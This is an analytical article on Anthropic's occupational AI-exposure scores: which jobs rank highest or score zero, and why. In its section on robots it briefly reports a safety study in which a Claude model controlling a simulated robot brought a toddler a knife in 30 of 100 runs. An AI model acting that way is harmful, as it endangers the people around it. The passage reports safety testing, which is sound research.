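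Marketing is also an example of how little usage a high score requires. Business and financial tasks, the category that includes these analysts' work, fell from 5.9% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 to 3.1% in August. But Anthropic analyzed a million conversations in August, so 3.1% is about 31,000. Even without the conversations unrelated to work, that is enough for many tasks to pass the minimum. Most marketing conversations would remain, since Anthropic found that 80% of the conversations that produced marketing content in 2026 were for work.

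The tasks most likely to remain uncovered are those done in person, such as presenting proposals to managers or directing survey interviewers. Advertising writers have a similar task, interviewing people to find out which features sell a product, but there are no May figures for it.

### The other five

The May 2026 data include three of the remaining five occupations, which allows a rough check on their scores. As with programmers above, the table shows how much of the working day the tasks with May figures would have to fill to produce the March score. The calculation uses the unweighted average of those tasks' automated shares.

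| Occupation | March score | Tasks with May figures | Average automated share | Working time required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 11 of 17 | 68% | 89% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives | 62.8% | 7 of 18 | 52% | 83% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% | 17 of 30 | 67% | 62% |
| Computer user support specialists | 46.8% | 9 of 16 | 74% | 54% |

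The figure for sales representatives stands out as hard to believe. It would require seven tasks to take up 83% of their time, leaving 17% for the other eleven, which include visiting or calling customers to demonstrate products and solicit orders, finding new customers at trade shows, arranging deliveries and checking stock. Some tasks without figures in May might have qualified in 2025, and heavy API use would lower the required share, though never below 62.8%. Claude's time estimates could also be wrong.

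The score for sales representatives is also doubtful because some of the conversations counted toward it may come from buyers. The covered tasks include answering customers' questions about products and prices, and recommending products that suit their needs. In 41% of the conversations about answering questions, the person was asking Claude to explain something. That person might be a sales representative preparing for a meeting or a buyer deciding what to order. Buyers at work would pass the filter for work-related use, and their questions would raise the score for sales representatives. Rental clerks rank third by volume of use because of a handful of tasks, including giving advice on a wide variety of products, and few of the people asking are likely to be rental clerks.

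Software quality assurance analysts and testers look for faults in programs before and after release. Their task list includes the most common task in the November 2025 logs, modifying software to correct errors. In the May data, monitoring how a program performs is 99.7% automated, and testing modifications to a system and tracking whether colleagues have fixed a bug are each 97% automated. There are no figures for designing test plans or updating automated test scripts, which LLMs do well and programmers often ask them to do. As with programmers' systems software, these requests were probably counted under other tasks with similar wording, so the missing figures are weak evidence that Claude can't do the work.

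Computer user support specialists help people with computer problems. Claude answers users' questions about software and hardware (66% automated), keeps records of faults and repairs (99%) and monitors the daily performance of systems (99.8%). The 94% figure for installing and repairing hardware and software is surprising, since Claude cannot physically handle equipment. More than half of that use consists of feedback loops. Claude may fix software faults directly. For equipment faults, the person presumably follows Claude's instructions, tries the machine again and reports the result, which Anthropic also classifies as automated. The tasks without figures include setting up employees' equipment and cables, inspecting deliveries and supervising staff.

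The figures for financial and investment analysts (57.2%) and information security analysts (48.6%) also have to be explained by inference. According to O\*NET, financial analysts use financial information to forecast how companies and markets will do, and present the results in reports and charts. Marketing analysts do similar work with different data. Many private investors ask Claude similar questions, but only work-related use counts, and Anthropic finds that requests for investment advice rise at weekends, along with personal use. For security analysts, the closest task with May figures is checking software components for weaknesses, a systems engineers' task with 67% automated use. Security analysts also assess risks, plan how to protect files and train colleagues in safe habits, and some of this work depends on knowing an organization and having authority within it.

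### What the ten have in common

People in all ten occupations work mainly with material that is already on a computer or can be scanned, and they mostly produce text, code, numbers or database entries. An LLM can therefore receive the whole task and return the whole result electronically. Sales representatives and user support specialists fit this pattern least well, since part of their work involves goods and machines, but their scores come from their digital tasks.

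That description also fits writers and editors, who are not in the top ten although people use Claude for their tasks more than for programmers'. Editors rank fourth by volume in May 2026, and writers and authors fifth. They miss the top ten because people automate less of this work and keep adjusting the text until they like it. When people ask Claude to rewrite copy to make it more readable, only 35% of the use is automated, and for evaluating manuscripts the figure is 10%. A task with 35% automated use scores at most 67.5%, before the formula accounts for tasks that do not qualify.

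Poets and creative writers are an even better comparison, because 12 of their 16 tasks have figures, a larger share than for programmers. But by Anthropic's count, just 13% of the conversations that produce creative writing are for work. Most of the rest produce fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry that people write for themselves. Observed exposure excludes this personal use.

Programmers, unlike editors, have a quick way to test whether a result is right. When code fails, it usually produces an error message that the programmer can send back to Claude. This probably explains why feedback loops are so common in computing and so rare in writing, where they make up about 1% of use for rewriting copy. Someone can also check a database entry against the invoice, and a second specialist can look up a diagnosis code. Work is less risky to hand over when the result is easy to check.

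The pattern is weaker for marketing and financial analysts. A reader can verify the figures in their reports, but can't tell whether a sales forecast was right until months later, after the company has acted on it. These two occupations seem to rank high because Claude can assist with many of their tasks. Customer service is somewhere in between, since customers will usually come back if their problem persists but may not notice a plausible wrong answer.

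### The age of the logs and the growth of agentic use

The usage behind the ranking dates from August 4 to 11 and November 13 to 20, 2025, several months before the May 2026 data. Between those two weeks, the automated share on Claude.ai fell from 49% to 45%, mainly because fewer people handed tasks over outright. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. A drop of that size takes two points off the score of a task that people do only in chat, so it would not have rearranged the top of the list.

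A two-week sample can miss a lot of seasonal work, such as tax work. When Anthropic switched to continuous sampling in 2026, it found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

Anthropic has released newer usage data since March but, as of its June 2026 report, no new ranking. That report compares the existing observed exposure scores with a survey in which workers say that AI can do more of their job than the scores suggest. The May 2026 data give each occupation's share of use and the patterns for each task, but no observed exposure scores. Their order is not a reliable update of the March list, since it would put librarians above programmers.

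The work has changed most in its length and independence. "Agentic" use means that Claude carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's counterpart for general office tasks, both work this way. On Anthropic's 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decides for itself, conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, so the tool itself appears to matter.

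Under the March formula, more delegation would raise a job's score, up to the share of the working day that its qualifying tasks fill. The score would reach that limit if all use of Claude for those tasks became automated. On the May figures, programmers' score would then rise from 74.5% to about 89%, and user support specialists' from 46.8% to about 54%. Scores would rise more in occupations where Claude mostly assists. A marketing analyst whose qualifying tasks fill 85% of the day would go from 64.8% to 85%, above programmers' current score.

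Any larger increase must come from tasks that did not qualify in 2025. Continuous monitoring is a good candidate because it suits software that runs unattended, and its use is now almost completely automated in several computing jobs. Claude's early users were highly technical, but the most recent ones bring tasks from lower-paid work, which could raise scores further down the list.

Rerunning the March calculation unchanged on 2026 data would be misleading, however. The earlier method assigned each conversation to one task, so a long session in which Claude writes, tests and documents a program would count once, though it covers three of a programmer's tasks. That would understate exposure. The minimum of 100 uses would overstate it, because Anthropic now samples at a higher rate and some tasks would reach the minimum without anyone using Claude for them more often. Anthropic would have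 to adjust both rules before a higher score could be taken as evidence of greater exposure.

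## Usage logs: the occupations that score zero

Cooks score zero because none of their tasks passed both the feasibility test and the usage test. If one task that took up only 2% of a cook's day had passed both, and people had used Claude only to assist with it, cooks would have scored 1%.

Massenkoff and McCrory say these workers score zero because their tasks "appeared too infrequently" in the Claude data to reach the minimum. That explanation is incomplete, because a task classed as infeasible in the 2023 ratings also scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. Many kitchen and workshop tasks probably score zero for this reason.

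The tasks that score above zero are concentrated in certain occupations. About 7.5% of tasks score above zero, and a typical occupation has about twenty tasks. More than half of occupations have no scoring tasks, compared with the roughly one fifth expected if those tasks were spread at random.

### Counting workers and counting occupations

*Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an unsigned online tally of Anthropic's scores, finds that 411 of 756 occupations (54%) score zero. These occupations employ 30% of workers, a figure Axios mistakenly gave as the share of occupations.

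The zeros make up more than half of the occupations but less than a third of the jobs, because zero-scoring occupations tend to be small. These figures imply that an occupation with a positive score employs, on average, nearly three times as many people as one with a zero. One likely reason is that the US classification divides manual work finely. It has separate entries for people who repair motorcycles, motorboats and lawnmowers, but a single entry for customer service representatives, whatever their employer sells. Someone using the list to choose a career could therefore overestimate how many jobs the zero-scoring occupations offer.

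Fortune (2026) reported the 30% figure correctly but described the jobs it covers as "requiring physical presence that no LLM can replicate". The score can't establish that, because it reflects what people did with Claude in two weeks of 2025. An LLM could help with some tasks that score zero, such as authorizing drug refills.

The broad categories that contain these jobs also have some theoretical exposure. Yanatma gives 16.9% for food preparation and serving, 18.4% for installation and repair, and 31.6% for protective services, which includes lifeguards. The figure for lifeguards alone is probably lower, because the category also includes police officers and detectives, who write many reports. The lowest figure, 3.9%, is for grounds maintenance.

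### The six jobs named at the bottom

Massenkoff and McCrory name six jobs that score zero but don't discuss their tasks. The table uses O\*NET's task lists to show what each job mostly involves and which part comes closest to something an LLM can do.

| Occupation | Main work | Closest to an LLM's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | Washing and storing dishes, cleaning the kitchen | Almost nothing |
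| Cooks | Preparing, cooking and portioning food | Planning menus, estimating supplies |
| Motorcycle mechanics | Taking apart, repairing and adjusting motorcycles | Working out a fault from its symptoms |
| Lifeguards | Watching swimmers, rescuing them, giving first aid | Keeping records of incidents and conditions |
| Bartenders | Mixing and serving drinks, checking ages, taking payment | Inventing drinks, planning bar menus |
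| Dressing room attendants | Assigning lockers, minding belongings, handing out towels | Answering questions about prices and rules |

Dishwashers are the simplest case. An LLM can explain how to get burnt sugar off a pan, but a person still has to scrub it. The same is true of most of a cook's or mechanic's work. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 feasibility ratings with a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical, and found that 79.3% of the physical tasks were rated zero. The other fifth were rated above zero, perhaps because many of them include some planning or paperwork.

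Mechanics also have to diagnose faults, which is mostly reasoning. Claude can suggest why an engine idles roughly or why a printer won't print. Questions about printers helped give computer user support specialists a score of 46.8%, but there are far fewer motorcycles than office computers, and a rider who asks why her own bike won't start isn't using Claude for work. A mechanic can also listen to the engine or connect a meter to it, which may be quicker than describing the noise to Claude.

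Lifeguards' work is hard to automate mainly because they have to be at the pool. They spend most of a shift watching, and software can analyze a video feed, but a pool still needs someone close enough to pull a swimmer out. Dressing room attendants are in a similar position when they mind people's belongings.

Customer service representatives deal with people all day and score 70.1%, so dealing with people doesn't by itself keep a job at zero. But their customers often type questions into a website, where Claude can answer them, while customers at a bar speak to the bartender. A bartender also has to notice when someone has had too much and persuade them to stop. A chatbot on a gym's website could easily do the attendants' task of explaining prices and rules, but the method that matches conversations to tasks would probably assign those questions to customer service.

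Even highly skilled jobs can have low exposure if they require workers to be physically present. To build their own index, Mouchel and colleagues gave models facts about each occupation, including how often workers talk face to face and how much responsibility they have for others' safety, and asked them to rate each task by the part that takes up most of the time. In the version tuned to Claude usage, general pediatricians scored 5%, down from 48% in the 2023 ratings. Some of that drop comes from the tuning, which favors models that give low ratings, but pediatricians also spend much of the day examining children.

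Unpleasant working conditions seem to matter less than physical work. Yu compared the theoretical exposure of 754 occupations with 21 working conditions, including hazards, outdoor work, repeated movements and little control over tasks. Jobs with more of these conditions tended to be less exposed to LLMs, but once Yu allowed for physical demands, wages, and the education, training and experience a job requires, the association was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Dangerous or dirty jobs may therefore score low mainly because they are physical and require less formal education.

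### Recipes and the filter for work

If all Claude use counted, cooks might well have a positive score, because people often ask for recipes. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. local time as on average, one of the biggest spikes of the day. At that hour, people at home are deciding what to have for dinner, while restaurant cooks are usually too busy to use Claude.

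Anthropic classified more than 80% of the conversations that produced a recipe as personal. Observed exposure counts only work-related use, so fewer than one in five recipe conversations could contribute to it. If a sample contained 500 recipe conversations, fewer than 100 would be for work, too few for a task to qualify. The 80% figure comes from spring 2026, after the two weeks of usage data used for the scores, but there is no obvious reason why home cooks would have been a smaller share of the people asking for recipes in 2025.

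Even requests from restaurants might not raise cooks' score. O\*NET lists developing recipes and menus among the tasks of chefs and head cooks, a separate occupation, while restaurant cooks mainly follow recipes, so Claude's help with a new dish would probably count toward a chef's task. If a recipe task did qualify for cooks and took up 3% of their time, it would raise their score to between 1.5% and 3%, still near the bottom.

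The same filter probably removes much of the advice that overlaps with the other five jobs, such as what cocktails to serve at a party. More than 80% of the conversations where Claude mainly gives guidance are personal too.

### AI use that a zero misses

People in zero-scoring jobs may still use AI at work. If a bartender drafts an email to a supplier with Claude, the email would probably count toward an office worker's task, and Anthropic's data would not include a delivery note that a cook translates with ChatGPT.

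Mouchel and colleagues therefore treat a zero as weaker evidence than a positive score. They say a zero could mean that people do the task without AI, that adoption is slow, that people use another company's product, or that the use is too rare to show up. When they tune their index to Claude usage, they give every task with a positive score full weight, but they give a zero less weight the more exposed their seven models judge the task to be. If the models' average rating is 0.8, the zero gets a weight of 0.2, while a zero for a task they all rate as unexposed gets full weight.

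This rule keeps the index from copying every gap in Claude's customer base. It is also circular, as the three researchers admit, because it uses the models' judgments to decide how much the usage data can correct them. The rule matters more for desk tasks with no recorded use than for washing dishes, where the models' judgments probably match the logs.

### The occupations in between

According to the online tally, 35 occupations score 40% or more and 310 score between zero and 40%. The average across all 756 is 7.7%, so those 310 must average less than 14%. At 14%, qualifying tasks would fill one to just over two hours of an eight-hour day, depending on how much of the use is automated.

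A job can move from zero to a low positive score when a single minor task reaches 100 uses, so a job at 1% may have more in common with jobs at zero than with one at 14%. Near the top of the ranking, about two dozen occupations score between 40% and 46.8%, the tenth-place score, so small changes in the data could move a job many places up or down.

Architects and engineers work largely at computers, but they also score low. Yanatma puts the theoretical exposure of architecture and engineering jobs at 84.8% and their observed exposure at about 5% of that, which works out at around 4%. These category figures are approximate, since Yanatma gives 35.8% for computer and mathematical jobs where the study's text has 33%, but an error of that size would still leave architecture and engineering with a low score. The low score may have to do with specialized design software and the need to check every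 result, two of the obstacles that Massenkoff and McCrory suggest.

### Robots and the jobs at zero

Jobs that score zero may still be open to automation by robots, which Anthropic's September 2026 study defines as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) describes the study's design in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Anthropic's researchers reviewed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and weighted them by working time and employment. For each physical task, they asked whether a robot can do it today, and in what surroundings: only in a place built for robots, such as an assembly line; in an orderly workplace, such as a warehouse; or somewhere unpredictable, such as a public road.

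Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time. Robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all working time. The index measures capability, so it is closer to theoretical than to observed exposure, and its percentages are not directly comparable with the March scores.

Nearly all of this automation is too expensive at present. Robots can compete with people on cost in 0.3% of job tasks, including packing, where they can do 97% of the work. Welding is more typical. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but automating the rest of the job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

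Anthropic projects that the share of working time for which robots are competitive on price will take 40 years to rise from 0.3% to 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 reports as about 3% a year. At that rate, prices would fall by 20% in about seven years, which would raise the share to only about 0.8%. After 40 years, prices would be around 70% lower than today.

Anthropic's key findings do not cover cooks or lifeguards, but their examples help place some of the six jobs. Nursing and general repair have little exposure, unlike driving and warehouse work, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. Motorcycle mechanics are probably close to general repair. Cooks are harder to place because a fast-food kitchen with a fixed menu is much more like an assembly line than a restaurant kitchen is. For dishwashers, a machine often does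 the washing already, but the worker handles greasy objects of every shape, which takes dexterity that robots still lack.

About 80% of working time goes to tasks exposed to robots or LLMs. Robots account for 34%, so at least 46% must be exposed to LLMs. The remaining fifth is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots don't have. Lifeguarding seems likely to fall largely in that fifth, because a rescue means reaching a panicking person in moving water. Bartending is less clear, because mixing a drink is easy to mechanize but customers may prefer a human bartender. Anthropic lists preferences and regulation among the barriers to robots.

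The workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, nearly the opposite of the group most exposed to Claude. Over the past 50 years, jobs with more robot exposure have had larger declines in wages and employment. Robots may not have caused all of that, since factory jobs also faced other pressures, including foreign competition. Still, a person who leaves office work for a warehouse to avoid LLMs could become more exposed to robots, which have a longer record of accompanying job losses.

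Anthropic finds that the amount of physical work robots can't do has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would take about 34 years to cover half of what remains. Forecasters have often expected faster progress. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that a real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a minister who predicted in 2005 that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

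Past trends could mislead in the other direction, because general-purpose AI models can now control robots. Astra, a general-purpose model that takes in text and images, has outperformed leading models built specifically for robots at manipulating objects. But robots in kitchens, bars and pools would have to work safely around people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in the written scenarios, but in the simulation they often misinterpreted their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, but a restaurant would need it to be very close to zero.

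Software other than LLMs also affects some of these jobs without replacing anyone. Yu points to algorithmic management, in which software takes over some of a supervisor's decisions, and cites research with hospitality workers who wanted changes to a system that assigns rooms. They complained about workload and control, which an exposure score does not measure.

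## Why office work and highly educated work score high

Workers at the top of Anthropic's ranking are better paid and more educated than those at the bottom. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those with zero exposure, using CPS data from August to October 2022, the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The comparison therefore describes the two groups before AI could have changed who was in them.

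The most exposed workers earned 47% more on average and tended to be older. They were 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian. Graduate degrees were also more common among them (17.4% compared with 4.5%).

Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, read these figures as describing "the lawyer, the financial analyst, the software developer, not the warehouse worker". Of the first three jobs, only financial analysts are in the top ten. Lawyers are also too few to be typical of the most exposed quarter of workers. According to the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* (2025), all legal occupations employ 0.8% of US workers, so they could make up at most about 3% of that quarter. Office and administrative jobs employ 12.2% and sales jobs 8.8%.

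### The limits of group averages

More than 80% of the most exposed workers have no graduate degree. The group's average pay is also a poor guide to what its members earn, because programmers and financial analysts earn much more than the customer service representatives and data entry keyers in the same group.

Almost any group of office workers would also look educated and prosperous beside the zero-exposure group, which consists largely of manual and in-person jobs, many of them badly paid. Comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with that group leaves out the 45% in the middle, who may well be more educated than the most exposed. They would be if more than about 13.5% of all US workers held a graduate degree, and the real share is probably a little higher. In that case, exposure would rise with education up to a point and then level off or fall.

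Everyone in an occupation has the same score, so the comparison can't show whether the more educated members of an occupation use AI more. It also can't separate the effect of education from that of pay, sex or the kind of work people do. Women hold most clerical and customer service jobs in the US, for example, which probably explains much of the difference in scores between the sexes. To find out whether education itself matters, it helps to look at jobs that need a lot of education but involve different work, and at office jobs that need little education.

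### Theoretical and observed exposure by job category

The table compares theoretical and observed exposure in nine job categories. The computing figures come from Massenkoff and McCrory's text and the others from Yanatma. The last column shows how much of the working day the qualifying tasks could fill, given that each scores between 0.5 and 1.

| Job category | Theoretical | Observed | Observed as a share of theoretical | Working time in qualifying tasks |
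|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 33% | 35% | 33–66% |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34% | 38% | 34–69% |
| Business and finance | 94% | 28% | 30% | 28–57% |
| Sales | 62% | 27% | 43% | 27–54% |
| Legal | 89% | 20% | 23% | 20–41% |
| Arts and media | 84% | 19% | 23% | 19–38% |
| Education and library | 62% | 18% | 30% | 18–36% |
| Architecture and engineering | 85% | about 4% | 5% | 4–8% |
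| Management | 91% | not given | not given | not given |

The scoring causes part of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure. If people used Claude for every feasible task but only for assistance, observed exposure would be half of theoretical exposure. In sales, the tasks that count toward observed exposure could fill as much as 54% of working time, not far below the 62% that feasible tasks fill. In architecture and engineering, they fill at most 8% of working time, while feasible tasks fill 85%, so the scoring can't explain that gap.

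Yanatma gives no observed figure for management. The article lists seven categories with relatively high use, and the lowest is education and library work at 18%, so management is probably below that. If so, management's observed exposure is at most a fifth of its theoretical exposure.

The theoretical figures are less certain than they look. Dezeen's *Architects and engineers among professions most automatable by AI according to Anthropic* puts architecture and engineering at up to 70%, not 85%, though it agrees that observed exposure is close to zero. Its headline describes what an LLM might do in these professions, not how people use Claude. The figures also appear to count tasks in full even if an LLM would need extra software to speed them up. If those tasks counted for less, computing would be unlikely to reach 94%, since only about one task in seven across the economy has the top rating.

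The order of the leading categories is more reliable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) averages seven measures of exposure and finds that business and finance, computing, sales, and office work are the most exposed, the same four categories that rank highest for observed exposure. One of the seven measures is the 2023 set of ratings that Anthropic's ranking relies on, but several of the others predate ChatGPT.

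### Education as an explanation

Education does not drive exposure. Office and administrative jobs average 34% exposure, compared with 20% for legal jobs and about 4% for architecture and engineering, which usually require more education. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers rank second and third overall, though neither job usually requires a degree.

Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that the tasks people use Claude for require modestly more schooling than the average task in the economy. O\*NET doesn't list the schooling each task requires, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the task's wording. The estimates average 14.4 years for tasks seen in Claude use, about the level of a two-year associate's degree, and 13.2 years for tasks across the economy.

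The method also makes it hard to separate education from the kind of work. The model was trained on the education levels of whole occupations, so its estimate for a task is high if the task resembles those of highly educated people. For example, legal secretaries search legal publications and databases for laws and court decisions relevant to a case. This resembles lawyers' work, and the model's estimate for it is 17.7 years of schooling, although a legal secretary's job requires 12.

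Even so, educated workers may use Claude more because it appears to speed up complex tasks more. Claude estimates that people finish high-school-level tasks about nine times as fast with its help, and college-level tasks about twelve times as fast. It succeeds slightly less often on harder tasks (66% at college level, compared with 70% below high-school level), but Anthropic found that complex work still benefits more after accounting for failures. Saving an hour of a well-paid worker's time is also worth more to an employer.

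Education makes no clear difference to how much of people's Claude use is automated. The share is about the same for simple and sophisticated requests, both in chat and in API traffic. Education could therefore affect a job's score through the number of tasks that qualify, but probably not through the extra weight given to automation.

### Work made of text and data

A better explanation is that the top ten occupations all involve digital text and data. The clearest evidence comes from comparing tasks within a job, since the worker's education is the same for each. In several teaching jobs, Claude use covers grading, advising students, writing grant applications and doing research, but not lecturing in person. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the hands-on research with laboratory equipment that takes up most of their time.

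The tasks that Claude covers require more education than the rest of the job in some occupations and less in others. Anthropic calculated how jobs would change if the covered tasks disappeared. Travel agents would no longer plan itineraries and would be left with printing tickets and collecting payments, which require less schooling. Property managers would lose routine work, such as keeping sales records and comparing rents with the market, and be left with securing loans and negotiating with architecture firms. In both jobs, the covered tasks consist mostly of handling information.

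Skilled manual jobs can also score low. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) rates the tasks described in job postings and averages the results by occupation. On its scale from 0 to 1, nuclear technicians score 0.042, almost the same as dishwashers (0.041) and short-order cooks (0.043). Nuclear technicians need considerable technical training, but much of their work involves equipment and radiation. The scores measure what AI could do, not how much it is used, but they show that training doesn't raise exposure if the work is physical.

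How much a job relies on text and data explains the difference between office and manual work much better than it explains the differences among office jobs. Lawyers work with text almost all day, yet legal jobs have lower observed exposure than sales jobs. The explanation fits architects and engineers somewhat better, because they often produce drawings and three-dimensional models. The New York City Comptroller noted in 2025 that Claude could produce only text, which limited its use for visual work.

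### Remote work

Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Remote workers already receive and return their work electronically, so a company can send the same files to an AI model without reorganizing much. UCLA Anderson Review, summarizing research by Schubert, reports that the occupations and companies with the most remote workers are adopting AI at the highest rates. Its examples include data entry and coding.

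*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) tries to measure the effect of remote work itself. In a simple comparison, firms whose share of remote jobs was ten percentage points higher in 2021 and 2022 were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to mention generative AI in later hiring. But firms with many remote jobs may differ in other ways, such as having more programmers, so the paper also uses differences in how well local labor markets suited remote work in 2019, before the pandemic. That method gives an effect of about 9.5 points, more than ten times as large. Because the two estimates are so far apart, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The paper also measures whether firms mention AI in hiring, which isn't the same as handing a job's tasks to AI.

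This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, since jobs are usually suitable for remote work because they consist of text and data. Remote work may also raise exposure by encouraging companies to put their records and procedures online. However, remote work can't explain why architects and engineers score so low, because many of them could do much of their work at home.

### Tasks that are easy to specify and check

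Handing work to AI is less risky when the results are easy to check, as they are in programming and data entry. It also helps if a short instruction can describe the whole task. Managers' tasks often meet neither condition. A manager deciding which of two teams should lose staff would have to explain the history, the personalities and the company's plans, and might not know for a year whether the decision was good.

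Anthropic's January 2026 report offers some support. Its API data contain only single exchanges, so nobody corrects Claude partway through a task. In November 2025, the success rate for API requests fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Anthropic suggests that people in chat break up the work and correct mistakes as they go. A company sending thousands of API requests can't do that, so it has good reason to choose tasks that are easy to specify. The gap between the two figures may also partly reflect differences in which tasks people choose to bring to Claude.

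Marketing analysts and sales representatives rank fifth and sixth even though their results are hard to check immediately. This suggests that easy checking probably affects how fully people hand over a task more than whether they use Claude for it at all. Under Anthropic's formula, full automation can at most double a task's score, but computing scores about eight times as high as architecture and engineering. Most of that gap must therefore come from how many tasks qualify and how much time they take.

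### Law, liability and specialist software

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest barriers such as legal constraints and software requirements, but they don't measure them or say how much each matters in a particular occupation. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which studies European workplaces, notes that adoption varies widely among occupations that AI could help to a similar degree. This suggests that workers and their workplaces also matter.

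Legal barriers to using AI are most obvious in law, where only a qualified person can represent a client in court, and a lawyer remains responsible for a document even if an AI wrote the first draft. Only 36 of 134 legal tasks appeared in the Comptroller's analysis of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025. Some may also be missing because lawyers use specialized legal AI products. But legal barriers don't always keep a job's exposure low, since medical records specialists rank fourth despite privacy law.

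Engineers face similar obstacles. An engineer who approves a bridge design is responsible if the bridge fails, and checking an AI's calculations properly may take nearly as long as doing them. The design may also exist only in specialist software that Claude couldn't operate in 2025. The theoretical rating allows for extra software, but someone still has to build it, connect it and persuade a firm to trust it.

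Yet in the Comptroller's figures, architecture and engineering tasks accounted for 4.7% of Claude conversations, though the category employs only 1.7% of US workers. Office and administrative tasks accounted for 7.8% of conversations, while that category employs 12.2% of workers. Relative to its share of employment, architecture and engineering therefore had more than four times as much Claude use as office work, but its later score was about an eighth as high.

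Part of the answer may be that the early figures included students. The Comptroller warns that it is hard to distinguish professionals from people studying a subject, while Anthropic's March ranking counts only work-related use. The minimum of 100 uses may also matter. O\*NET divides engineering into many small specialties, each with its own tasks, so moderate use could be spread across dozens of tasks that all fall short of the minimum. In office work, many more people do similar tasks.

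Surveys leave it unclear how much architects use AI. Dezeen cites an American Institute of Architects study in which only 6% of practicing architects used AI regularly, but another Dezeen headline gives a figure of 41% from the Royal Institute of British Architects. The surveys cover different countries, and "regularly" is a stricter test than using AI at all. Even the higher figure would be compatible with a low score if architects mostly use AI for emails and other general office work.

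The gap may also be large because the theoretical ratings are too high. Mouchel and colleagues found that some ratings fell sharply when models received more information about how people do a job. Management's 91% seems likely to fall in the same way. An LLM can draft a budget or a staffing plan in minutes, but a manager spends much of the time getting other people to agree to it. If the ratings overstate what is feasible, the low use in management is less surprising, and use can grow less than the table implies.

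### The contrast with earlier automation

Until recently, economists expected automation to spare highly educated workers. The classic account is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules that a programmer had written. Computers replaced people in routine tasks, such as calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly, and made people more productive at tasks whose rules nobody could fully state. For example, a lawyer with a searchable database could do better research.

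This theory fitted the data well. Using descriptions of US jobs and employment records from 1960 to 1998, the three economists found that routine work declined from the 1970s onward, especially in industries that adopted computers quickly. This shift could explain about 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from people with the same job title spending less time on routine tasks.

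LLMs learn patterns from huge numbers of examples, so they don't need a programmer to write down the rules. They can write a persuasive letter even though nobody can give a complete set of rules for writing one. Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that pattern-recognition software had played little part in the spread of computers. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) describe how LLMs and advances in robotics have reduced the technical obstacles to automation that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne identified in their 2017 forecast.

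Brookings finds that highly educated, well-paid metropolitan areas now look the most exposed to generative AI, though earlier forecasts considered them fairly safe from automation. It expects these areas to gain the most from the technology and also to bear the greatest burden if AI displaces workers.

Anthropic's ranking only partly reverses the old pattern. Autor and colleagues listed record-keeping and repetitive customer service among the tasks that computers would take over, and data entry keyers and customer service representatives are near the top of the new list. They put legal writing and managing others among the tasks that computers would support, and AI is still used much less in legal and management jobs than it theoretically could be. They also put selling in that group, but sales jobs have the highest ratio of observed to theoretical exposure. LLMs are now used for some of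 the work that earlier computers left to people, and they continue to take over the clerical work that remained.

Data entry survived the first wave of office computers partly because people still had to read untidy documents. Ordinary software could store and add up figures decades ago, but it often couldn't read them from such documents. Autor and colleagues gave reading scrawled handwriting on a check as an example of a nonroutine task. An LLM can now read many of these documents, and the work doesn't require a law degree or professional license.

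## Other rankings and the effect of who uses Claude

Most people who use AI at work use something other than Claude. In a national online survey from August and November 2024, 73% of workers who used AI on the job named ChatGPT and 12% named Claude, according to figures that Yin and Ogut tabulate. Respondents could name several products. Work done with other products does not count toward Anthropic's scores.

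Yin and Ogut call this problem platform selection. The users of one AI product are not a representative sample of the workforce, so its logs reflect both what a job involves and who uses the product. The table compares their figures for Claude use in February 2026 with each category's share of US jobs.

| Job category | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise (API) use |
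|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Arts and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Sales | 8.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
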